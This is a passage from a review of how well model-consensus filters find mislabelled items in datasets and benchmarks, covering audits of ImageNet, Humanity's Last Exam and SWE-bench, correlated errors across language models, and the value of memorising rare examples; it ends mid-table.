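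The same calculation works for two milder rules that Guo tested:

| Images flagged when | Share of images flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One ResNet-50 classifier misses | 25% | 28% | 63% |
| Four particular models all miss | 10.8% | 41% | 40% |
| All 66 classifiers miss | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

Guo found that precision follows a fairly smooth curve as the rule gets stricter. Each time the share of flagged images halves, precision rises by a factor of about 1.4. Half as many flags at 1.4 times the precision contain 0.7 times as many wrong labels, so each halving also loses about 30% of the errors the filter would have caught. The curve predicted precision for two other families of classifiers on the same images with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. It was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a later set of images collected in the same way. There, 67% of the images that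 all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels, compared with the 46% the curve predicted.

Recall is probably low because a wrong label goes unflagged if even one of the 66 classifiers reproduces it. All of them learned from labels made by the same process, so they probably learned some of the annotators' habits. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in the ImageNet labels that their workers had corrected. The models that agreed most often with the original, wrong labels agreed least often with the corrections. Larger models tended to match the wrong labels more often, and the corrections less often, than smaller models did.

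Giving one model more attempts has a similar drawback. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult photographs, kept images that a model called CLIP misclassified in each of 324 crops at different zooms. Guo ran the same 324 crops through ResNet-50, using images it had misclassified at the standard crop. At least one crop produced the given label for 90% of the correctly labelled images, but also for 78% of the wrongly labelled ones, presumably because some crop showed an object that looked like the wrong class. Language model pipelines that accept an answer key once any of many attempts matches it also risk accepting wrong answers.

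Unanimity itself adds little. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave the label, and took the same number of images from those with the lowest averages. Of these, 58% had wrong labels.

### What remains after people have chosen the items

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. Annotators then kept only clear pictures of a single object. Guo had one volunteer check 200 of the images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 and judged 14 of those labels wrong (10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%).

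A filter built from the classifiers that selected these photographs would flag all of them, and about nine in ten of its deletions would be mistakes. Guo applied a similar selection rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no human selection afterwards, and 24% of the chosen images had wrong labels. The comparison is loose because the photographs differ, but the annotators' work is the most likely reason that only about one in ten labels is wrong here.

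Two strong models were poor substitutes for the volunteer. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. This method found 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet photographs that classifiers had got wrong, but on ImageNet-A it found only one of the 14 wrong labels the volunteer had found. Two models that find most of the wrong labels in one set of images may therefore miss nearly all of those in another.

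Humanity's Last Exam also consists of questions selected because models failed them, so its error rate gives a rough idea of how precise such a selection rule is on expert-written text. Using AI tools and human experts, FutureHouse reported that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to check its accuracy in full.

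The organisers, Phan and colleagues, later put the figure at 18% for a similar subset. Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. The organisers' figure rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to mark an answer as disputed. By any of these counts, the experts accepted the answers to most of the questions that every model had failed.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger revision, released in February 2026, in which a team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts each, and in-house experts decided what to keep. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because it lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. The repairs also cover ambiguous wording, missing conditions and faulty notation, so 1,143 isn't a count of wrong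 answers.

Repairing questions whose original wording or answer was wrong raised the accuracy of eight models on those questions by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. Much of the models' apparent failure there was therefore due to errors in the benchmark. The rise may be inflated, though, because the experts used model answers to help find faults and propose repairs. If an expert accepted a mistake that the models shared, the repair would also raise the models' scores.

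### Using the models' ability as well as their votes

Counting votes gives weak and strong models equal weight. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, take differences in model ability into account. They collected answers to about 21,000 items in seven benchmarks from 114 models of widely varying ability. Four of the benchmarks involve choosing the best response to a request, and three are multiple-choice tests in maths and science.

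They then fitted an item-response model, a tool that psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that a model's answer matches the label:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so the probability is close to c for very weak models and close to d for very strong ones.

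If the label is right, stronger models should match it more often, even on a difficult item, and d should be near 1. If it is wrong, weak models will sometimes match it by accident while strong models avoid it. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second version explains the answers better. These hypothetical values, with a = 1 and b = 0, show the two patterns:

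| Ability (θ) | Chance of matching a right label (c = 0.25, d = 1) | Chance of matching a wrong label (c = 0.5, d = 0) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 34% | 44% |
| 0 | 63% | 25% |
| 2 | 91% | 6% |

Of the 874 items the detector flagged, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective (either answer was defensible). With subjective items left out of the ranking, 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled. Precision falls further down the list. Counting both mislabelled and subjective items, it was 93% in the top half, which implies about 69% in the bottom half. Precision also falls with fewer models. With the full panel, 98% of the top 100 were mislabelled, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

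Many of the errors were obvious on inspection. In one question, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150. The correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options, so a filter that changed the key to the option the models chose most often would have replaced one wrong answer with another. A calculus question had the right answer until someone converted it to multiple choice and marked the wrong option, and a later benchmark copied the error.

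The figures of 95% and 81% depend on GPT-5.4's judgments, however, which is a weakness. GPT-5.4 read arguments for and against each label, written by models on the panel, and decided which side was better. If it shares a mistake with the strong models on the panel, a correct label counts as an error that the detector found. When Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the panel, the ranking hardly changed, but this doesn't rule out a shared mistake. They also read several hundred of the most suspicious items themselves, which makes the top of the list more trustworthy than the rest.

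A second weakness is that Land and Bikel assumed every label was right in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because they lacked the expertise to judge them. Experts wrote the questions, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it was included. The detector flagged six of the 165 questions, and the study counts all six as false alarms. This barely affects the overall precision, but it means the detector wasn't properly tested on the questions where shared mistakes are most likely.

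On each of the six GPQA questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models settled on the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the answers alone aren't enough to distinguish this pattern from a wrong label. The method therefore improves on vote counting when an item is merely hard, but it flags counterintuitive items as label errors.

The detector can't score items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because such items show no difference between weak and strong models. Land and Bikel set these items aside and read the 27 of them on which the models' answer contradicted the label. They judged 22 to be mislabelled, five to be subjective, and none to be hard but correctly labelled.

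Of the 22, 15 came from one part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, which weakens what looks like excellent precision for unanimous failure. Each pair in that part has a correct, very short response and a long, formatted one with a planted factual error, to test whether models prefer style to accuracy. In one pair, the short response describes a trick for recognising powers of three but contains no code, although the request was for a Java solution. The long one has working code but calls a constant 3 to the power of 20 when it is 3 to the power of 19. Land and Bikel reasonably prefer the working code. Someone training a model to give weight to small factual errors could defend some of the other labels in this group. In those cases, a unanimous vote for the longer response might reflect a shared bias towards length.

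Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for convergent failures in MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. They used only three models, two of them small open ones. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. Nobody then checked those 134 keys, so the study doesn't show what share of them were wrong.

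Some of the suspected label errors may be questions that the models misread in the same way. When two of the models both disagreed with the answer key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. That fell to 26% or 27% after Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers between questions. Wrong keys would produce some of this agreement, but so would pictures that mislead all three models. The suspects were most common among questions about fine visual detail, at 14.4%, where small models might well misread the same picture in the same way. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore call the suspects candidates for human review.

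### When the label is a set of tests

In programming benchmarks, the label is usually a set of tests, which is wrong if it rejects good solutions or accepts bad ones. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Three software engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team confirmed any fault they found.

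The auditors judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks seriously flawed. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task, for example, is to write a program that reads Python type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

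Deleting all 138 tasks would have removed 82 flawed ones and 56 that apparently had nothing seriously wrong with them. Those 56 make up more than a tenth of the benchmark. o3 had solved some of the 138 on some attempts, so the precision of 82 out of 138 is for a looser rule than "never solved".

A successful attempt didn't prove that the tests were fair either. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In at least one of them, the model's written reasoning used release notes from its training data. A filter that keeps any task some model can solve would keep these tasks.

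OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which confirmed 200 as broken. In another, five engineers reviewed each task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and identified 249 as broken. The filter's precision was therefore 70% according to the first review and 87% according to the second.

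The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that were too lax, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Lax tests let incomplete solutions pass, so a filter that flags only failures can't find them. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the best model, which passed 80.3% of the tasks, must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark.

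### Why the figures range from 10% to 95%

| Data | Items checked | Checked by | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---:|
| ImageNet-A | Images that defeated ResNet-50, then human selection | One volunteer | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Questions selected for model failure | Experts | 18–29% |
| Ten test sets | Flags from confident learning | Crowd workers | 15–90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks o3 didn't reliably solve | Engineers | 59% |
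| ImageNet | Images all 66 classifiers missed | Two relabelling projects | 61–69% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks an automated filter flagged | Agents or engineers | 70–87% |
| Seven mostly text benchmarks | Top 200 of a ranked list, subjective items left out | GPT-5.4 | 95% |

Some of this variation comes from how many labels were wrong to begin with. If only 1% of labels were wrong, the failure rates measured on ImageNet would give a precision of 11% instead of 61%.

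The models' accuracy on correctly labelled items matters just as much. Only 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10's test set disagree with the most common human answer, yet when Guo applied one of the strictest filters there, seven of the 13 flagged images had wrong labels. Those classifiers were roughly 145 times as likely to fail unanimously on a wrong label as on a right one, because they rarely misread correctly labelled photographs. On ImageNet the ratio was only about 13, because the many similar classes and crowded scenes make the classifiers fail together on many more correct labels.

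The source of the label errors has a similar effect. Many of the errors that Land and Bikel found came from mechanical rules or from copying an earlier mistake, often on questions that good models find easy. Strong models can correct a key that gives the wrong number of apples, but they are less reliable at judging an expert's answer to a question written to defeat them. The hard maths problems in the training pipelines described earlier fall between these cases, because their keys are of uncertain quality and the questions are near the limit of the grading model's ability. None of these audits examined flagged problems of this kind, so their percentages are not safe estimates of the precision of those flags.

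The standard for a wrong label also varies. Land and Bikel count subjective items as errors in their 81%, while Guo counts a label as correct if its object appears anywhere in the picture. Northcutt and colleagues count a label as wrong if reviewers fail to agree on it. Comparing two filters requires applying the same standard to both.

### How many discarded items to check

When a developer estimates a filter's precision from a simple random sample of the discarded items, the number to check is approximately

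n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the share of discarded labels that are wrong, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Since p is unknown beforehand, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes about 96 items, and a margin of 5 points takes 385.

These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the set being sampled, unless the set is small, in which case fewer items are enough. The same 385 items would be enough for the 463,000 problems that Mistral's difficulty filter removed, even though that is less than one in a thousand. For the 134 suspect questions in MMStar, a sample of 57 would give a margin of 10 points, and checking all 134 would be little extra work.

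The sample must come from all the discarded items. A developer who reads only the most suspicious ones will overestimate the precision of the rest, as the fall in precision from 93% to 69% in Land and Bikel's list illustrates. Sampling important groups separately also helps. If a rare topic makes up 5% of the discarded items, a sample of 385 will contain only about 19 items on that topic, with a margin of error of about 22 points. That is too wide to tell whether the filter is mostly removing errors there or mostly removing what the model needs to learn.

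A filter may discard some correctly labelled items even if a small audit finds none. If a reviewer checks 100 discarded items and all 100 labels are wrong, up to about 3% of the discarded items could still have correct labels. For the 110,000 exam questions that Rastogi and colleagues dropped, 3% would be 3,300 questions. To estimate recall, the reviewer would also need to check a sample of the items the filter kept.

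A larger sample doesn't correct the reviewers' own errors. Guo tested the volunteer who checked ImageNet-A by mixing in 30 images with known answers. Of the 14 wrong labels where a decision was possible, the volunteer accepted four, a miss rate of 29%. The volunteer rejected no correct labels. Adjusting for this raises the estimate for ImageNet-A from 10% to 14%. The 60 images that the volunteer marked as unclear could change the estimate more. The error rate would be 7% if all 60 labels were right and 37% if all were wrong. To narrow that range, Guo would need better evidence about those images, such as the judgment of a reviewer who knows the subject or a record of what was photographed.

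## Do models make the same mistakes? Measurements of correlated error

A consensus filter protects correct labels only to the extent that its models make different mistakes. Language models often get the same questions wrong, and researchers measure this overlap in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### Three measures of shared mistakes

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 four-option questions. A gets 30 wrong. B gets 25 wrong, including 15 that A also got wrong. On nine of those 15, they choose the same wrong option.

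When both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 9/15 of the time, or 60%. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would agree about 33% of the time.

Error correlation ignores which option the models choose. If A and B erred independently, they would both be wrong on 7.5% of the questions (0.30 × 0.25), but they are both wrong on 15%. The correlation rescales this excess:

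(0.15 − 0.075) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 0.38

The co-failure rate applies to a whole pool of models. If model C gets 20 questions wrong, including six of the 15 that A and B both miss, the co-failure rate of the three models is 6%. If their errors were independent, it would be 1.5%.

The co-failure rate matters most for a consensus filter, because it determines how many correct items the filter can delete. Agreement also matters if the filter requires the models to choose the same alternative answer, but high agreement doesn't mean that shared mistakes are common. Two models that are both wrong on only one question, and choose the same option there, have 100% agreement. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore multiply agreement by a measure of joint failure. In the example, at least one of A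 and B is wrong on 40 questions. Both are wrong on 15 of those (37.5%) and choose the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15 (60%), so they share a wrong answer on 22.5% of the 40.

### Models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On 14,042 four-option questions answered by 71 models, pairs of models chose the same answer on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. On 12,032 questions answered by 349 models, most of them with ten options, pairs chose the same answer on 42% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 13% for random choices. Every pair among the 349 models agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs among the 71.

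Random choice is a weak baseline because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. Any two test-takers who know a little about the subject will therefore choose the same wrong option more often than chance. The result still matters for filtering, because a correct label may be flagged as an error whenever models choose the same wrong option, whatever the reason.

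Kim and colleagues also looked at which pairs of models agree most. On the four-option questions, their fitted agreement for an average pair from different developers is 60%. A shared developer adds about two percentage points. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to about 74%. On the larger set, a shared developer adds about seven points and a shared architecture about eight, while the same increase in accuracy adds five. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Counting them as two votes would be a mistake, but nobody could tell that from the developers' names.

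These shared errors distort the results when one model's answers replace the answer key. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the substitute model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted the mistakes they shared as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They wanted a measure that adjusts for accuracy, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Their measure, called CAPA, is

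κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models' output probabilities match. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, assuming they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on average, and each question has four options, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives κ = 0.28, compared with 0 for independent models.

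Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. On both benchmarks, similarity rose strongly with accuracy. They checked whether hard questions explained the trend, but models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to restore diversity among models.

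They also tested whether differences between models are useful in training by fine-tuning larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the smaller models that supplied the labels. Gains were bigger when the two models made less similar mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy, and after adjusting for them it was −0.35. On some test questions, the smaller model was right but the larger model was wrong even after training on the true labels. When trained on the smaller model's labels instead, the larger model got 42% of these questions right, so it had apparently learned something from the smaller model that it lacked. A filter that dropped labels the larger model disagreed with could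 remove exactly the examples it learned this from.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer in specialist subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%, and two models choosing among the wrong options at random would average 67%.

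A single model can also repeat a mistake often enough to look certain. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who sampled each question 50 times. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases on it, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases that answer contradicted the answer key. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and was wrong in 36% of the cases where it did.

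GPT-4.1 therefore confidently contradicted the key in about 37% of cases (0.77 × 0.48). If most of these contradictions were due to wrong keys, more than 18% of the keys would have to be wrong, which is unlikely because two other experts had to answer each question correctly before it was admitted. A rule like Mistral's, which compares one model's majority answer with the key, would probably have removed mostly sound questions from this benchmark. Current models score well above GPT-4.1 on it, so their share of confident contradictions should be lower.

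Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The comparison accounts for each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters, so it is fairer than one based on random choice.

| Claude model | Questions both models missed | Same wrong option | Expected from letter habits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

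The excess for Opus could be due to chance, and all three samples are small. But both developers' models gave most of the shared wrong answers repeatedly, so asking the models again wouldn't have exposed the errors.

### How often every model fails

Kim and colleagues measured correlated error between pairs of models. To assess a filter with more than two models, we need the co-failure rate, which is how often all the models get the same question wrong. Chen measured this rate directly on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, 67 models from 21 developers, including the leading models of mid-2026, all missed the same 17.

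Chen tested whether the pairwise correlations could have predicted this 5.2%, using a statistical model in which each language model has a score on each problem and fails when that score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, fitted so that each pair of language models fails together about as often as it actually did. In simulations, all 67 language models failed on only 2.3% of problems, or between seven and eight of the 330.

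The shortfall grows with the size of the pool. In a simpler version of the model, the prediction was accurate for two language models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen's proof about pools of three or more models implies that better measurements of the same pairs wouldn't fix this, so an engineer has to count the items that every model fails.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate rests on 17 problems, so the true co-failure rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. The choice of statistical model matters even more. An earlier version of the analysis used a less suitable type of correlation, and its prediction was 32 times too low.

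Chen found similar rates on other tasks where models had to produce an answer, but not on multiple-choice science questions:

| Questions | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Hardest level of the same maths collection | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| GPQA Diamond, options removed | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

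The last two rows show the effect of format. On the 79 questions that models answered in both formats, removing the options raised the co-failure rate from zero to 12.7%, while average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 20 models guess at random among four options, the chance that none of them picks the keyed one is only 0.3%. A consensus filter built from a large mixed pool of models will therefore flag almost nothing on multiple-choice data, whether an item is merely hard or has a wrong key.

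Models in smaller pools can also all be wrong on the same item in multiple-choice tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. All nine models disagreed with the label on 51 items. Their error rates averaged 32%, so if their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been about 0.04.

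All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, matching the label on 290 and giving a wrong label on 29. All nine were wrong on 51 items in total, so more than half of these unanimous failures were convergent. Nine models choosing at random between the two wrong labels would agree only 0.4% of the time. If the human majority is right, a filter that deletes only convergent failures would still have removed 29 correctly labeled items, and one that relabels them would have got all 29 wrong.

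Kohli converts the average error correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent models above 2.6. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges counted as 3.5, got 3.4 and 2.9 on two further sets of preference data. Here too, the effective number is a poor guide to the co-failure rate. Raising 32% to the power of 2.18 gives 8.6%, but Kohli's models all failed on 5.1%.

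In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers (0.39 on average) than between models from the same developer (0.44). The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that mixing model families barely reduces how often models jointly accept false claims. Asking Kohli's models to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

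### When consensus works well

Even so, a vote among models can be a very good way to pick an answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested several ways of choosing the best of 12 solutions that one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote for each problem. In one method, four models from different developers solved the problem independently, and Liu chose the solution whose answer most of them shared. Liu compared this with four trained reward models, which read and score each solution.

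| Share of problems with a correct choice | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most common answer among the 12 | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best of the four reward models | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Consensus of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

Consensus did at least as well as the best reward model on every set without any training, but its lead over that model is within the noise. The two AIME competitions have 30 problems each, so the difference between 36.7% and 40.0% is a single problem. The lead is firmer over the other three reward models on MATH-500 and over three of the four on GPQA. A reward model trained on maths is less useful for science questions, whereas models can vote on any subject.

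Consensus works best when there are many possible wrong answers, as on maths problems. All four models agreed on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and on those they were right 99.5% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, a unanimous answer was right only 70% of the time.

The models also need to be similarly accurate. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member of a very uneven panel. Manrique and colleagues' 15 models ranged from 58% to 91% accuracy, and their majority vote scored 84%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one dataset and scored 6.5 points below its best member on another.

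It also helps if the models differ. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different families. Tieman and Markou looked for differences that company names don't reveal. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after adjusting for length and the characters used. Pairs whose answers gained less from being compressed together tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, none of which used those prompts. The link was modest. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between this kind of difference and shared errors averaged −0.22. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote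 than equally capable groups.

These results don't show that consensus is good at overruling labels. Liu scored the votes against the answer keys, so every vote that differed from a key counted as a mistake. On MATH-500, the four models' vote matched the key on 95.6% of problems and differed on the other 22. If all the keys are right, a filter that followed the vote would be wrong on all 22.

### Wrong keys look like shared mistakes

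The reverse problem affects all these measurements. When a key is wrong and the models are right, the study records a shared mistake.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose 50 out of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key. Two models err independently, and when they err they pick at random among the false options. They have no tendency to share mistakes. These are the results that a researcher who trusted the keys would expect to see:

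| | Both models 70% accurate | Both models 95% accurate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions both appear to get wrong | 126 | 51 |
| Same answer on those questions | 54 | 46 |
| Agreement when both appear wrong | 43% | 91% |
| Error correlation | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Goel and colleagues' similarity | 0.07 | 0.47 |

With correct keys, the last three rows would be 33%, 0 and 0 in both columns. As models improve, wrong keys account for a larger fraction of their apparent errors, so wrong keys alone can make better models seem to share more mistakes.

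Wrong keys are a poor explanation for the mistakes that mediocre models share. If two models are 40% accurate on ten-option questions, the same 5% of wrong keys raises their agreement from 11% to only 12%, far below the 42% that Kim and colleagues found on mostly ten-option questions. Goel and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the models still made many mistakes, and at 50% accuracy the same wrong keys would raise their similarity measure by only 0.02. Wrong keys are a much better explanation for the few questions that the best current models still miss.

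The co-failure rate is more sensitive to wrong answer keys, because a few of them can account for most of it. Chen's 17 problems are about nine more than predicted, so if roughly nine of the keys were wrong, most of the gap between 5.2% and 2.3% would disappear. Wrong keys would produce exactly the pattern Chen describes, in which every model fails on the same small set of problems and pairwise correlations don't predict it. A filter built from the 67 models would flag these 17 problems, and its precision could be anything from 0% to 100%. A mathematician could check the 17 competition problems by hand in a few hours.

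Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Chen all assume in their main results that the answer keys are correct. Goel and colleagues' check on difficulty doesn't address wrong keys, because an easy question can have a wrong key. Chen corrected a different fault, in the program that extracted answers from the models' replies. That fault had made one model's measured accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points.

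Kohli's study comes closest to directly testing whether doubtful labels explain the correlation. The label chosen by a majority of 100 annotators can still be poor if the annotators were split, so Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of them agreed. The effective number of votes rose from 2.18 to 2.67, still far below nine. Doubtful labels seem to explain a small part of the correlation in this study, and shared mistakes most of the rest.

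Models' errors can also be correlated for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the correct option to a different letter each time. Apart from overall skill, the strongest shared pattern in the models' correct answers followed the letter of the correct option, not the content of the question. Most of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, little shared pattern remained, and what remained depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

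Scoring faults may also have inflated some of Liu's figures. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same apparently wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions, and their vote was right on only 46% of the full set. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four, scored 85% on MMLU-Pro questions in Chen's tests. A gap this large suggests Liu's prompts or marking lost many correct answers.

Manrique et al. and Liu also examined individual questions that all their models had missed. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian law questions. In two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models favored a more concrete one. Manrique et al. attribute the other three to an ambiguous question, a contested legal doctrine and a document that the models hadn't been given. Liu examined six GPQA questions on which four models gave the same answer and the marking program rejected it. In two, the answer was correct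 but in a different format.

Liu considers the other four to be real shared mistakes. In one, all the models made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. In another, they gave per mole the same energy that the key gives per gram, which is a mistake only if the question asked for the energy per gram. By the researchers' account, six of these 11 unanimous failures were shared mistakes, and the other five came from the questions, the marking or missing information.

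## Training with and without the suspect items

A filter that deletes correctly labelled items does harm only if the model trained on the remaining data performs worse as a result. To check this, researchers train one model with the suspect items and another without them, then compare the two on the same test.

### Why rare examples can be worth memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to keep items that look like errors. It treats a dataset as a mixture of many groups, some common and some rare, that differ so much that a model can't be accurate on a group without having seen a member of it.

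Suppose there are 1,000 rare groups, each supplying one item in 10,000. In a training set of 10,000 items, about 368 of these groups will appear exactly once. Those groups will also make up about 3.7% of the items the model is later given, so a filter that deletes their 368 examples could lower accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points. Nothing else in the data predicts the labels of these examples, so the model has to memorise them. This also makes them indistinguishable from one-off labelling mistakes, so a model that learns the rare groups will memorise the mistakes too. In this theory, memorising a mistake does little harm, because without the mistaken example the model would probably have got that group wrong anyway.

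Feldman measures how far a model memorises an item as

memorisation = P(model gives the label, if trained on the item) − P(model gives the label, if not)

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated this quantity by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of a dataset. Networks fit nearly everything they train on, so a high score mostly means that networks predict a different label from the given one when they haven't trained on the item. Brodley and Friedl's filters use the same kind of disagreement to flag items.

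About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring images included mislabelled ones, so the correctly labelled images among them must have helped accuracy considerably more than average. But a threshold of 0.3 is much looser than a consensus filter's, so this experiment doesn't show what deleting only the most extreme items would do.

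A second experiment shows which test images account for the drop in accuracy. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of a memorised training image and a test image, where training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They removed these training images, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained.

| Test images | Accuracy with the images | Accuracy without |
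|---|---:|---:|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

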